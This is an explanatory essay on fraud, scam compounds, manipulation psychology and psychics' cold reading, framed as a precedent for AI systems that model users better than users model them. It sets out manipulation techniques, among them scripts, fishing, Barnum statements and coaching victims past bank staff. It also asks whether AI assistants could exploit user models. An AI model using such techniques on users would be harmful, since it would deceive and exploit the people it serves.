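# Con Artists, High-Pressure Sales and Fraud as Precedents for People Facing AI That Models Them Better Than They Model It

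## What does it mean for one person to model another better than the reverse?

Fraud is taking money or something else of value by deception. Con artists commit a kind of fraud that depends on first winning the other person's trust. Psychics and high-pressure sellers, many of whom never break a law, use some of the same skills. In all these trades, the practitioner has a fair idea of what the other person believes, wants and will do next, while that person has a poor or false idea of whom they are dealing with. Here, a target is anyone a seller or fraudster approaches, and a victim is a target who has lost money or something else of value.

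### One fraud from both ends

After his wife of 43 years died, an American named Simon went online for company and almost at once met a woman called Emily. Over the next few months, Emily took $800,000 from him. According to Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), which carries an investigation by the Associated Press and the documentary programme FRONTLINE, Simon also had to repay $185,000 he had borrowed and pay tens of thousands of dollars in extra tax on the money he had withdrawn and lost. As far as he knew, he had found a companion, and encryption kept their messages private.

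Emily did not exist. The reporters used leaked documents and cryptocurrency wallet addresses to trace Simon's money to a compound in Myanmar that had thousands of victims. They also found Emily's profile and hundreds of pages of the conversations. Whoever wrote as Emily knew she was invented, knew the purpose of the friendship, and had months of Simon's words to work from.

Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar, has described the same trade from the operator's side, though in a different case from Simon's. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) reports that his orders were to pose as Ella, a 28-year-old Singaporean, and make each target fall in love within four days. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people at once, using software built on American companies' AI models, while supervisors walked between the desks with electric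 batons. The records he smuggled out list some 50,000 targets in a single month, including a widowed tailor in Kurdistan and a dairy farmer in Georgia, and each was supposed to believe that Ella had singled them out.

### Theory of mind and asymmetric modeling

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to work out what another agent believes, wants and intends. Nearly everyone has it and uses it all day, for instance to guess why a friend has gone quiet. It can also be nested ("I think that you think that I think"), and there is a formal theory of whether someone who manages fewer of these steps can still catch out someone who manages more.

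Asymmetric modeling means that one party predicts another's beliefs, wants and actions better than the reverse. A rough test would be to stop Simon's correspondence at some point and ask both sides to write down what the other believed, wanted and would do in the coming week. Simon's answers would have been almost entirely wrong, since the person they described did not exist. Even mediocre answers from the operator would have been much more accurate.

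Someone who models another person better than the reverse is not necessarily good at reading people. A person with ordinary or even poor theory of mind can have the advantage if the other side is badly enough informed. The advantage is also not harmful in itself. Parents predict small children far better than small children predict them, and a good nurse often knows what a frightened patient will ask before the patient does. The advantage can do harm only when the better-informed party wants something that is bad for the other and has a way of getting it.

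A user model is what an AI system stores or infers about the person it is dealing with, much like a fraudster's picture of the target. Scam compounds keep a cruder version on paper. Reuters' *Scammers' abandoned Cambodia compound exposes brutality and banality of fraud* (2026) reports that an abandoned site in Cambodia contained a profile of a 73-year-old Japanese retiree, with his phone number and bank balance, and another of an American woman who had disclosed that she was a victim of domestic abuse.

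### Where the advantage comes from

Those profiles are evidence of the most obvious source, reading the individual. The fraudster finds out what this particular person has, lacks and fears, and fits the approach to it. Much of this information comes from the target, who has good reason to talk in a friendship or romance. Popular accounts of con artists dwell on this skill, and it may well matter a great deal in a fraud that lasts for months, but it takes a lot of time. Koorimannil's 50,000 targets a month come to more than 1,600 a day, which would leave under a minute for each even if he worked around the clock. Most of them can have had little individual attention from him, though his software may have added some.

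A fraudster who knows how people in general react can succeed without knowing much about the particular victim. Stajano and Wilson (2009), in *Understanding scam victims*, studied scams that the BBC programme *The Real Hustle* had investigated and recreated, and identified recurring patterns of behaviour that hustlers have learnt to exploit. Because the scams were chosen for television, they are a poor guide to how often such tricks fail. Complaints to the authorities also show fraudsters exploiting such patterns. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, telephones older people who have lost money to callers posing as its staff. The FTC (2025) reports that many of them said they were more likely to comply because they believed the caller was from a federal agency or the police, and that threats of legal action made them act before they had time to think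 or consult anyone. Such a caller needs to know only that people tend to defer to officials and to hurry when threatened.

Fraudsters also have a script, which they have used hundreds of times on people hearing it for the first time. Some of the costliest impersonation frauds, according to the FTC, begin with a fake security alert, often in the name of a bank, and the caller then persuades people to move their money to "protect" it. In some cases, callers also coach victims on what to tell bank employees (Almazora, 2026, *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says*), so the fraudster has prepared for the clerk's questions before the victim knows there will be any. The Cambodian compound had written scripts for love scams and for impersonating police, and rooms fitted out as Singaporean and Australian police offices. A club chess player who has memorised an opening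 trap can beat a stronger player who has never seen it, and a fraudster with a script may likewise succeed without being any better than the target at thinking about other minds.

The remaining source, hiding one's own aim, differs from the others because it makes the target worse at understanding the fraudster without teaching the fraudster anything about the target. Simon may have reasoned well about what a woman in Emily's position would feel and want, but because he started from a false premise, reasoning better would have made him more confident in a false conclusion.

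Real frauds mix all of these, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes, but trying to separate them is useful because they call for different defences. Keeping personal details private should hinder a fraudster who reads individuals, but would do little against a script that works on nearly anyone. Someone else who has seen the script before can recognise it for the target. Checking who the other party is and what they stand to gain helps against a hidden aim.

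### Persuasion, manipulation, pressure and fraud

Ordinary persuasion is an attempt to change what someone believes or does by giving them reasons they can examine. Manipulation influences a person in a way they would object to if they saw it clearly, such as by playing on guilt, loneliness or a false sense of urgency, and it need not involve false statements. In high-pressure selling, the seller openly wants to make a sale and the product usually exists, but the seller limits the customer's time to decide or makes it hard to refuse, for example by offering a price that expires that night or by not leaving the customer's home. Fraud requires knowingly deceiving someone, for gain, about something that matters to their decision.

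Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation, and no single definition seems to cover every case. One view defines it as influence that bypasses reason, but a warm smile and pleasant music in a shop do that too, and few people would call them manipulative. A second view defines it as influence that leads the target into a mistake, such as a false belief or an exaggerated fear. This excludes the salesman who wears down a customer who understands exactly what is going on. A third view defines it as pressure that stops short of force, which includes that salesman but excludes the smooth liar. In the study of fraud, the second definition covers most cases and the third covers much of the rest.

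The line between hard selling and fraud is no clearer, because a seller can use a false warning to sell a real service. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), a statement to Congress, cites a complaint about Restoro and Reimage, tech-support sellers operating in Cyprus. The FTC alleged that they used deceptive telemarketing or pop-up messages about computer security to sell people repairs they did not need. A buyer in such a case has a receipt and perhaps a repaired computer, and may never learn that anything was wrong with the sale.

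A victim who is only half deceived is a harder case still. FRONTLINE's *Inside the World of Scams* (2026) includes the story of a woman in love with an online partner called Donnie. Somewhere in the back of her mind she knew that he did not exist, and everyone in her life had warned her for months, but she knew she would send the money anyway. The person writing as Donnie was clearly lying, but it is much less clear that the lie is what persuaded her. If something else did, an account of fraud as the planting of false beliefs leaves it out. The law makes a similar distinction. A civil claim for deceit generally requires a victim who relied on the lie, while the offence of fraud in England since 2006 depends on the dishonest statement and the intention behind it, whether or not anyone believed it.

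Asymmetric modeling occurs in all of these categories. A high-pressure seller has a script and knows how people behave when hurried, although the customer knows that this is a sale. A fraudster has the same advantages and also conceals the aim. Even an honest persuader may understand an audience far better than the audience understands the persuader.

### How much money fraud takes

Americans sent 3 million fraud reports to the FTC's complaints database in 2025 and reported losing $15.9 billion, up from 2.6 million reports and over $12 billion the year before. Reported losses have risen by nearly 430% since 2020. Investment scams accounted for about half of the 2025 losses, more than $7.9 billion. Impostor scams were reported most often, with over a million reports and $3.5 billion in losses.

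The FBI keeps a separate count of internet crime. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports 1,008,597 complaints and nearly $21 billion in losses, including more than $17.7 billion from fraud. AARP, the American association for people over 50, notes that the FBI and FTC data overlap, so the two agencies' totals cannot be added together. The FBI collects reports of internet-based crime, while the FTC covers consumer scams more broadly.

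Both agencies count only what people report, and most victims report nothing. The FTC has tried to estimate total losses. One study used customer records from nine of the agency's fraud cases to check which victims had ever complained. In cases with average losses under $1,000, 2.0% had, compared with 6.7% in cases with higher average losses. For 2024, the complaints database held $154 million in losses below $1,000 and $12.6 billion in losses of $1,000 or more. Dividing the smaller sum by 0.02 gives $7.7 billion, and dividing the larger by 0.067 gives about $188 billion. With less rounding, the FTC's total is $195.9 billion.

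The estimate is less reliable for very large losses. None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, yet losses of that size made up 93% of the money people reported losing in 2024. Nobody has measured how often these victims complain, so the FTC also ran the calculation assuming that they all do. On that assumption, the $11.8 billion in reported large losses needs no scaling up, and the estimated total drops to $31.3 billion.

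| Size of loss | Reported in 2024 | Share assumed reported, high estimate | Share assumed reported, low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | 6.7% | 100% |
| Estimated true total | | $195.9 billion | $31.3 billion |

Neither assumption is very believable. A person who has lost a house deposit has more reason to complain than one who has lost $1,500, but also more to be ashamed of. Simon went to the police and the FBI but has kept the crime from most of his family. The truth presumably lies between the two totals, but the higher is six times the lower. News reports often give only the higher figure, as Fortune does with its "close to $200 billion".

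Newer figures for people aged 60 and over have the same weakness. They reported losing about $3 billion in 2025, but *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026) gives the FTC's estimate of their true losses as between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion. According to Almazora, losses above $100,000 made up 6% of this group's loss reports and 70% of the money, so the estimate depends nearly entirely on the guess about large unreported losses. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (Novak, 2026) quotes the FTC's acknowledgment that the scale of underreporting "is not well understood", particularly when losses are high. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts online losses in 2025 at $148.2 billion. That estimate builds on the FBI's reported total and is more than seven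 times as large, so it must also rely on some assumption about victims who don't report.

It is also unclear from surveys how many victims report fraud. In earlier FTC surveys, 4.8% of fraud victims said they had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about companies. When AARP surveyed 1,696 adults in January 2026, 25% of those who had experienced fraud said they had reported it to local police, and 73% had contacted their bank or another financial institution. The gap probably reflects what each survey counted. The frauds in the FTC's surveys were mostly small, with a median loss of $100 in 2017, whereas AARP asked about stolen information as well as stolen money. Many victims seem to contact an institution that might recover their money without reporting the fraud to anyone who keeps statistics.

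### Why people compare this with AI

An AI assistant may remember a user's health worries, quarrels, income and how they write when tired, for years. The user knows little about how the assistant works, what it has kept, or what its maker trained it to bring about. The assistant has also been trained on far more human conversation than any con artist could hear in a lifetime, which seems to give it something close to knowledge of how people in general react, and researchers have begun to measure how well such systems persuade. But an assistant may have no aim that conflicts with the user's, and a detailed model of the user would also let it give good advice, as a family doctor's long memory does. Whether the situation resembles fraud in more than the unequal knowledge is an open question, and the answer depends partly on which source of advantage matters most when humans deceive each other.

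## Do skilled manipulators read minds better than other people?

A common explanation for con artists' success is that they have unusual insight into other people. Some psychologists have held a version of this view about psychopathy, a set of personality traits that includes low empathy, impulsiveness and a readiness to exploit others. They argue that psychopathic people don't feel what others feel but understand fairly well what others think, which would suit them to deception. If manipulators do read minds better, then talent largely explains why they understand their victims better than their victims understand them. If they don't, the advantage must come from something else, such as a practised script or a hidden aim.

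### How psychologists measure theory of mind

In one widely used test, Reading the Mind in the Eyes, participants look at photographs of the eye region of faces and choose the word that fits each person's state of mind. A similar test uses voices. False-belief tasks involve someone who has the facts wrong. For example, a man puts his keys in a drawer, his wife moves them while he is out, and the participant has to predict where he will look. In the Movie for the Assessment of Social Cognition, participants watch a 15-minute film of four friends who cook dinner, flirt and insult each other, and then answer 45 questions about what the characters think, feel and intend. Participants' wrong answers show whether they missed a character's meaning or read too much into it.

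Some of these tests are poor measures of theory of mind. A participant can do well on the eyes test by matching expressions to words, without working out what anyone believes. In all of the tests, the participant only observes. Con artists talk to one person, watch how that person responds, and can correct a bad guess in the next sentence. The tests don't measure this ability, or whether someone who understands another person can get that person to do something.

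### Small deficits in manipulative people

*Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies with 7,463 participants. People with more psychopathic traits tended to do slightly worse on tests of inferring what others think or feel, with a correlation of −0.126. If both measures follow a bell curve, the more psychopathic of two randomly chosen people will get the better score about 46% of the time. Earlier meta-analyses found stronger correlations between impairment on such tests and both depression (0.28) and schizophrenia (around 0.5).

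Psychopathic people's deficit was about the same for working out others' thoughts and beliefs as for working out their emotions, which counts against the theory that they are bad only at working out emotions. Song and colleagues suggest that psychopathic people may manipulate others through assumptions and shallow flattery, without understanding them.

The evidence does not establish that manipulators are bad at reading people. In samples from prisons, forensic units and psychiatric institutions, the correlation was −0.107, with a margin of error from −0.237 to 0.023, so there may be no deficit in those groups. But even the top of that range would be a negligible advantage. Individual studies disagree, as expected when the typical one had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect this small. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, a 2021 review, cites several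 studies that found no substantial deficit in psychopathic adults or callous young people. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, a 2024 review, includes a study of 110 adults in which those with more psychopathic traits shared other people's feelings less but were no worse at taking their perspective. *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* collected 66 studies of empathy in people assessed for psychopathy, but the results were reported too unevenly to combine.

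The other large analysis, *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025), pooled 14 studies with 5,328 participants. It covers the "dark triad", psychologists' name for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cynical, calculating readiness to use people) at the levels found in the general population. Machiavellianism had a correlation of −0.089 with cognitive empathy, the understanding of what others think and feel, and so accounted for less than 1% of the variation in it. The correlation for narcissism was 0.061, too small to distinguish from zero.

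Those studies used questionnaires, so they show how well people believe, or are willing to say, they understand others. Shukla and Upadhyay cite earlier work in which self-reported empathy reflected the motivation to empathise more than the skill. The links with sharing other people's emotions were several times stronger, at −0.291 for Machiavellianism and −0.347 for psychopathy. Indifference may be more useful to a fraudster than insight, since someone who doesn't mind a widower's distress can go on taking his money without understanding that distress especially well.

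### Evidence on the other side

Szabó (2020), in *Behind the Mask of Manipulation*, argued that ordinary tests don't engage the kind of thinking manipulators use, and built a new test from recorded dialogues. Participants heard characters flatter, play the victim and lie to each other, with no narrator to explain what anyone was thinking. They then answered questions such as whether John thought that Penny knew what Sheila wanted. Among 123 Hungarian students, those higher in Machiavellianism did better after Szabó controlled for narcissism and psychopathy, though the simple correlation was not significant. A second sample of 334 students in the United States did not show this advantage. In both samples, higher psychopathy was associated with worse performance.

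Szabó also found that listeners who took a more cynical view of the characters understood the manipulative stories better. Someone who assumes everyone is selfish will be right about selfish people, and can seem perceptive without having worked anything out. That assumption wouldn't help much with an honest and trusting target, though.

Some psychopathic traits may go with a keener grasp of what other people think and intend, according to Dolan (2025) in *Researchers studied psychopathy and mind-reading ability. One result was particularly surprising*, an article for the news site PsyPost. The article covers a paper by Gillespie and Abu-Akel (2025), *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors*. Both researchers also worked on the 2023 meta-analysis. They showed the dinner-party film to 92 volunteers, 64 of them women, with an average age of 20. Those who scored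 higher on "meanness", which covers callousness and a willingness to exploit people, made fewer mistakes, and in particular were less likely to read too much into a scene.

The scores are odd. The questionnaire has 19 questions on meanness, each scored from 0 to 3, so the maximum is 57, and these volunteers averaged 43.98. *Further Evidence for Reliability and Validity of the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure* (van Dongen, Drislane and colleagues, 2016) reports an average of only 16.12 among patients in forensic psychiatric institutions who answered a Dutch translation of the same questionnaire. It is hard to believe that a group of mostly female students and other healthy young adults was nearly three times as callous. If the answers were scored backwards, however, the true average would be 57 minus 43.98, or 13.02, which looks much more normal.

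| Scale (maximum score) | 2025 volunteers, as published | 2025 volunteers, reversed | Dutch public | Dutch forensic patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boldness (57) | 26.10 | 30.90 | 31.08 | 30.59 |
| Meanness (57) | 43.98 | 13.02 | 12.26 | 16.12 |
| Disinhibition (60) | 40.84 | 19.16 | 11.46 | 26.66 |

Gillespie and Abu-Akel describe their averages as "somewhat higher" than those in other community samples and point to one study with similar numbers. But that study's averages (49.3, 35.8 and 36.0) would be ordinary if it used a 1-to-4 scale for each answer. The 2025 volunteers can't have been scored that way, because at least one scored 4 on disinhibition, and the lowest possible score on its 20 questions would have been 20.

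If the answers were scored incorrectly, the finding would reverse, and the more callous volunteers would have made more mistakes, as one would expect from the 2023 meta-analysis. The possible error is inferred from the published averages, and only the original answers could confirm it or rule it out. The study does not appear to have been corrected. Until someone checks those answers, it is weak support for the idea that callous people see others more clearly.

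### Are these the right people to study?

A more serious objection to nearly all of this research is that its subjects are poor stand-ins for people who make a living from fraud. A student who scores high for Machiavellianism may never have swindled anyone, and a psychopathic prisoner may be in prison for assault. A talent for reading people might therefore be common among successful con artists and still not show up in these samples.

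*Pretending to Be Better Than They Are?* (2021) provides the most direct evidence. It compared imprisoned fraudsters with a control group and found that the fraudsters were better at recognising fear and surprise but worse at recognising happiness. On questionnaires, they rated themselves higher than the control group did for taking other people's perspective. They also scored as less psychopathic and less inclined to manipulate others by making them feel worse or by being insincere.

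The objection gains strength whether or not those answers were honest, because either fraudsters aren't especially psychopathic and decades of research on psychopathy has little to do with them, or questionnaires are a poor way to study them. The recognition test is harder to fake, and recognising fear would help a fraudster notice that a target is about to back out. It would be less use to someone who works by text message, as the operators behind "Emily" and "Ella" did. *Empathic competencies in violent offenders* (Seidel, Pfabigan and colleagues, 2013) compared 30 violent offenders with 30 other men and found the offenders less accurate at recognising emotions. Studies that treat prisoners as one group may therefore miss a real strength among fraudsters. Even so, nobody seems to have tested fraudsters who weren't caught.

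One way round the problem is to measure deception itself instead of personality. In *You can't kid a kidder*, Wright, Berry and Bird (2012) had participants lie or tell the truth to each other face to face, while the listeners judged which it was. The better liars were also better at catching liars. This would be expected if both skills depend on theory of mind. According to Scientific American, psychological theories of lying hold that they depend on it and on general abilities such as planning and attention. But Live Science's *Liars* reports that neither IQ nor emotional intelligence was related to success at either task, so it is unclear what the shared ability is. People who lie a lot may simply have learnt what lies sound like.

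*Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive* (Wright, Berry and colleagues, 2015) combined a similar task with questionnaires on the dark triad and found that the good liars did not have manipulative personalities either. This supports the objection about sampling, since people with dark personalities are probably the wrong group to search for skilled deceivers. It also leaves open that some people are good at both telling and spotting lies. But most people spot lies little better than chance, so being better than average at it is a modest achievement.

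### Judging who is vulnerable

A manipulator might have no general gift for reading minds and still be good at picking victims. Wheeler, Book and Costello (2009), in *Psychopathic Traits and Perceptions of Victim Vulnerability*, showed 47 male students short clips of people walking and asked how easy each would be to mug. Students with more psychopathic traits were better at telling past victims from non-victims. Book, Costello and Camilleri (2013), in *Psychopathy and Victim Selection*, found much the same among 47 inmates of a maximum-security prison in Ontario. Inmates who scored higher on the interpersonal and emotional side of psychopathy more often gave the person's walk as a reason for their judgment.

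Later studies have narrowed the result. *Identifying vulnerability to violence* (Ritchie, Blais and colleagues, 2018) tested 291 students and found the link in men but not in women. *Psychopathy and Perception of Vulnerability to Criminal Victimization* (Dinkins and Jones, 2021) tested 247 people and found it only when men judged men of their own race. Participants who had committed crimes were no more accurate, which counts against the idea that offenders learn this skill by committing crimes.

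Some of the apparent accuracy may also be bias, since an observer who calls everybody a victim will identify every real victim correctly. In another paper with the main title *Psychopathy and Victim Selection*, which tested whether empathy or reading faces affects these judgements, people high in one group of psychopathic traits were more likely to label both victims and non-victims as victims. The body-language cues that are supposed to give victims away are also doubtful. The thesis *The convergence of psychopathy, self-rated vulnerability, and other-rated vulnerability* found no significant correlation between these cues and different types of past victimisation.

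A person's walk is more useful to a mugger than to a fraudster, who wants to know about savings, loneliness or a recent bereavement. Wheeler and colleagues mention an earlier study with a similar result for people watched in conversation, which is closer to how a con begins. Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy's *Psychopathic Individuals Can Use Your Personality Traits to Detect Vulnerability* (2022) describes a later study of whether psychopathic people assume that certain traits, such as being outgoing, make someone easy to exploit, and whether real victims have those traits. Even if such assumptions are accurate, they are knowledge about types of people, which one offender can pass on to another in a sentence.

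### How far scripts, practice and selection can go

Nobody has measured what share of a fraudster's advantage comes from each source, but a fraud may need little insight into individual people. Suppose an operation sends the same opening message to 50,000 people, about the number on the monthly list that Koorimannil smuggled out, and one in a thousand eventually pays. The operator gets 50 victims without having to guess in advance who they would be, because the targets sort themselves by replying. Mistaking a sceptic for a likely victim wastes only a few minutes, so even the bias in the walking studies would do a fraudster little harm.

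Practice can also make a caller seem perceptive. A caller who has heard "my daughter thinks this is a scam" 200 times has a good answer ready. The target may think the caller understands her family remarkably well, but the caller only needed to recognise a common objection, and a colleague could have written the reply. Some scam compounds rely on trafficked workers and written scripts. The traffickers are unlikely to choose these workers for their insight, which suggests that ordinary people can do much of this work.

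Selection also helps explain why the belief in gifted manipulators is so common. Victims describe the guesses that worked on them. The same guesses were wrong for other people, who hung up or deleted the message and so have no story about a stranger who saw through them.

For frauds aimed at large numbers of people, scripts, practice and selection could plausibly supply nearly all of the advantage, on top of ordinary theory of mind. This explanation is weaker for a con that lasts months or depends on one wealthy target, because a script can't cover everything a particular person will say. An operator with an ordinary memory can still reread the messages and spend more time thinking about the victim than the victim has reason to spend thinking about the operator. Exceptional insight might make a difference in these cons, and fraudsters' skill at recognizing fear is a small hint that it does,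 but no one has tested the con artists most likely to have it.

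## How do psychics and mentalists seem to know strangers?

Psychics claim to see a stranger's past, future or dead relatives, and mentalists produce the same effects on stage to entertain. A good reading seems to show the exceptional insight that researchers have mostly failed to find in manipulative people. The customer, called the sitter, has never met the reader but may leave within an hour convinced that the reader knew all about a brother's death or a failing marriage.

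Much of this is cold reading, which means seeming to know a stranger by using general statements, visible cues and the stranger's own reactions. In the classic account, *Cold Reading*, Hyman (1977), a psychologist who once read palms for money, recalls that he came to believe in palmistry. Then a fellow performer suggested telling clients the opposite of what their palms indicated, and those readings were just as successful.

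In cold reading, the psychic or mentalist opens with something true of most people, watches the reaction, develops or drops the guess, and repeats the process. The stranger fills in the names and events, and may later remember hearing them from the psychic or mentalist.

### The parts of a reading

Barnum statements are personality descriptions so general that nearly everyone accepts them, such as "you are harder on yourself than people realise". Psychologists named them after the showman P. T. Barnum, whose circus supposedly had something for everybody.

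Base rates, meaning how common something is in a group, make the next guesses more specific. Hyman advises cold readers to study polls and official statistics, because a client's age, schooling and home town predict many of their opinions and worries. Psi Encyclopedia's *Cold Reading*, an overview by the psychologist Chris Roe, gives a rule of thumb from the trade: people under 25 mostly worry about sex and relationships, those up to their mid-thirties about jobs, money and the home, and those over 45 about their health and marriage. The client's clothes, hands and accent narrow the guesses further.

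Fishing means getting sitters to reveal facts without realizing it. The reader phrases a question as a statement and pauses, or asks about one thing to learn another. If the reader says that someone close to the sitter has been ill, a sitter who replies "my husband" has revealed that they are married.

Psychics and mentalists make some statements that can't be wrong because they cover both a trait and its opposite, such as "you're easy-going, but you can dig your heels in." They also ask negative questions that work with either answer. If a stranger answers no to "you don't work with children, do you?", the guess was right. If the stranger answers yes, the psychic can claim to have sensed children.

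When a guess misses, the reader widens it or changes its meaning. Roe describes a stock routine in which the reader first mentions an acquaintance in uniform, then suggests a nurse, and finally a postman bringing news from the acquaintance. Readers also prepare for misses by saying at the start that messages arrive in fragments and that the sitter must help make sense of them. Hyman considers this the most important advice, because it gives the reader an excuse and prompts the sitter to search for a match.

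Roe reserves "cold reading" for following a sitter's unspoken reactions, and uses "warm reading" for drawing on what the sitter says aloud. Most writers call both cold reading. In hot reading, the reader has gathered facts beforehand. An assistant might once have searched a coat left in the hall, but now a name and a social media account may be enough. A hot reader knows something about the particular person, as the scam compounds did from their written profiles of targets. People who sell psychic readings by post to thousands at once have to rely more on stock statements.

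### An invented reading

Suppose a woman of about 60 comes alone to a psychic she has never met.

| The reader's line | What it guesses | What she gives away | The updated guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| "People lean on you, and they forget to ask how you are." | Nothing, since it suits almost anyone | She smiles and nods | She will cooperate |
| "I have an older man here, and something about the chest." | By 60, most people have lost an older male relative, often to heart or lung disease | Her father had a bad heart; she sounds calm | An old loss, probably not why she came |
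| "He's not the reason you're here today." | Her calm was a real clue | She looks down | Someone else matters more |
| "It's someone nearer your own age." | A husband, sibling or friend | "My brother" | A brother, dead or estranged |
| "He's not around you the way he was." | Fits a death, a quarrel or a move abroad | "Not since March", and her eyes fill | He died in March |
| "It was very sudden." | Roughly an even chance | She shakes her head; he was in hospital for months | A miss |
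| "Sudden for you, I mean. You thought there was more time." | Recovery from the miss | She had meant to visit | She feels guilty |
| "You could be so close, and then not speak for weeks." | A trait and its opposite | It was years, over their mother's house | An unsettled quarrel about property |
| "He's showing me a key, or some papers." | Any house has both | She still has his key | A detail to bring back later |
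| "He says the house doesn't matter now. He knows you wanted to come." | What she hopes to hear | She cries and thanks him | Stop here |

She told the psychic about her brother, the hospital and the quarrel, and she gave a specific meaning to the psychic's vague remark about a key. She may still tell her friends that the psychic knew about all four.

The reader's skill at hearing her tone helped a little, but nearly all the information came from her answer, as some hypothetical numbers show. Suppose the reader first thought there was a 35% chance that she had come about her husband, 30% about a parent, 10% about a brother or sister and 25% about anyone else. Suppose also that people sound calm when they mention their father 20% of the time if he is the reason for the visit, and 80% of the time if he isn't. Her calm then cuts the chance that she came about a parent from 30% to about 10% (0.06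 divided by 0.62), but raises the chance for a brother or sister only from 10% to 13%. When she says "my brother", that 13% becomes near certainty.

Answers that split the possibilities evenly are powerful because each one halves what remains. Five of them reduce 32 possible stories to one.

A psychic or mentalist who gets no answers can make more guesses. One television medium reportedly offered 72 first names in one show. For *A Newspaper Survey*, Blackmore (1997) asked newspaper readers about specific-sounding facts, such as having a cat, a scar on the left knee or a bad back. According to Roe, nearly a third agreed with each of several such statements. If six independent statements are each true of 30% of people, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%.

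Blackmore used a survey to test whether psychics impress people because clients underestimate how many others a statement fits. Her respondents instead thought the statements were more likely to be true of other people than of themselves. But they might have judged differently in a session with a psychic who seemed to be speaking only to them.

### Why people accept general descriptions

The best-known experiment is Forer's, reported in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). Forer gave 39 psychology students a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions, and a week later handed each a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, mostly from an astrology book sold at a newsstand. The students rated how well the sketch revealed their personality on a scale from 0 to 5. The average rating was 4.26, and 34 of the 39 students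 gave it a 4 or 5.

On average, the students marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. All but one said they tended to be self-critical, but only 12 said some of their aspirations were unrealistic. The most critical student accepted only five statements and rated the sketch 2 but the questionnaire behind it 4, which suggests that people can doubt a reading and still trust the method.

Forer had no comparison group, so his experiment can't show whether students would have liked an accurate description any better. Norman Sundberg later made that comparison in a study Hyman describes. Each of 44 students saw a fake sketch and one that two experienced psychologists had written from the student's own test results, and 26 chose the fake. Hyman takes this as a sign that fakes are more persuasive. But 26 out of 44 is close to what chance would give, so it is safer to conclude that students couldn't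 tell which sketch was theirs.

*The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviews several decades of such studies. People usually rate a sketch as more accurate when told it is "for you" than when told it is for people in general, and they prefer flattering sketches. The status of the person delivering the sketch matters little unless the sketch is unflattering. Ritual seems to help too. In one experiment that Hyman cites, people who had given an astrologer their month and year of birth rated a stock sketch at 3.76 out of 5, compared with about 3.2 among people told it was generally true. Those who also gave the day rated it higher still.

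People don't have to be very gullible for this to work. Dickson and Kelly point out that people accept many Barnum statements because the statements are true of them. Experimenters asked people separately whether a sketch was accurate and whether it described them as unique individuals, and people said it was accurate but not unique. The mistake is to treat an accurate statement as evidence of special knowledge, and people are less likely to make it when someone asks whether the statement sets them apart from others.

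### Has anyone tested cold reading itself?

A cold reading opens with a Barnum sketch, but there is much less evidence about what follows. In 1985, Dickson and Kelly still listed the use of clients' posture and behaviour as a subject for future research. *The cold reading technique* (1988) analyses a spirit medium's performances in detail but does not measure how much each part of the technique adds. Skeptic's *How to Convince People You Are Psychic* describes a session in which the mentalist Ian Rowland gave readings and then revealed that he had used cold reading. The revelation did not affect participants' hope, but the session was a demonstration with no control group.

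The closest thing to a controlled test examined whether mediums could do more than read ordinary cues such as clothing. *Testing mediums* (Jarrett, 2005) describes how Ciarán O'Keeffe and Richard Wiseman had five mediums each give five sitters an hour-long reading, 25 readings in all, under conditions meant to remove those cues. The experiment found no evidence of mediumistic ability. This fits the idea that mediums depend on such cues, but showing how much the cues help would have required the same mediums to give readings with the cues restored.

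The claim that clients misremember psychic readings rests mostly on anecdotes. In one, Hyman watched a client talk for 75% of a tea-leaf reading and then insist that she had not said a word. Most accounts of cold reading assume that clients remember hits better than misses, but Roe found little evidence that they do.

It is also unclear whether knowing the tricks protects anyone. *Using the NIATx Model to Implement User-Centered Design of Technology* (Gustafson, Maus and colleagues, 2016) describes how designers of a website for older Americans looked to cold reading for ways to reduce scams, because each of its techniques has a corresponding "block". They began discussing these with older people, but the people they spoke to were so worried about scams that the designers dropped the idea and built a closed site for vetted users instead.

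### Being understood and feeling understood

A client may trust a reader who has worked something out about them, or one who has merely made them feel understood. Hyman retells a magician's story of a reader in the 1930s whose client wore a wedding band, expensive jewellery, a cheap black dress and shoes for sore feet. The reader concluded that she had recently been widowed, had lost her income and was now working on her feet. He also guessed correctly that she wanted to remarry and felt guilty about it. He did infer these things about her, though people may retell the story because he was right.

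An experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel shows the other extreme, in which the advice uses no knowledge of the person at all. People described a serious personal problem and then asked yes-or-no questions of a counsellor in the next room, whose answers came from a table of random numbers. Participants couldn't tell, and the typical participant was sure that the counsellor had understood the problem and given sound advice.

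Hyman notes that clients who believe a reader knows one thing by mysterious means tend to assume that the reader knows everything, and so they open up. A reader who starts with only a script can therefore end the hour with an accurate picture of the client's fears and finances.

### Are chatbots mechanical psychics?

Hyman compared a 1960s computer program to a psychic, calling it "a primitive cold reader". The program, Joseph Weizenbaum's Doctor, imitated a psychotherapist by turning patients' statements into questions and using stock phrases when it found no match. People became emotionally involved with it even after learning how simple it was.

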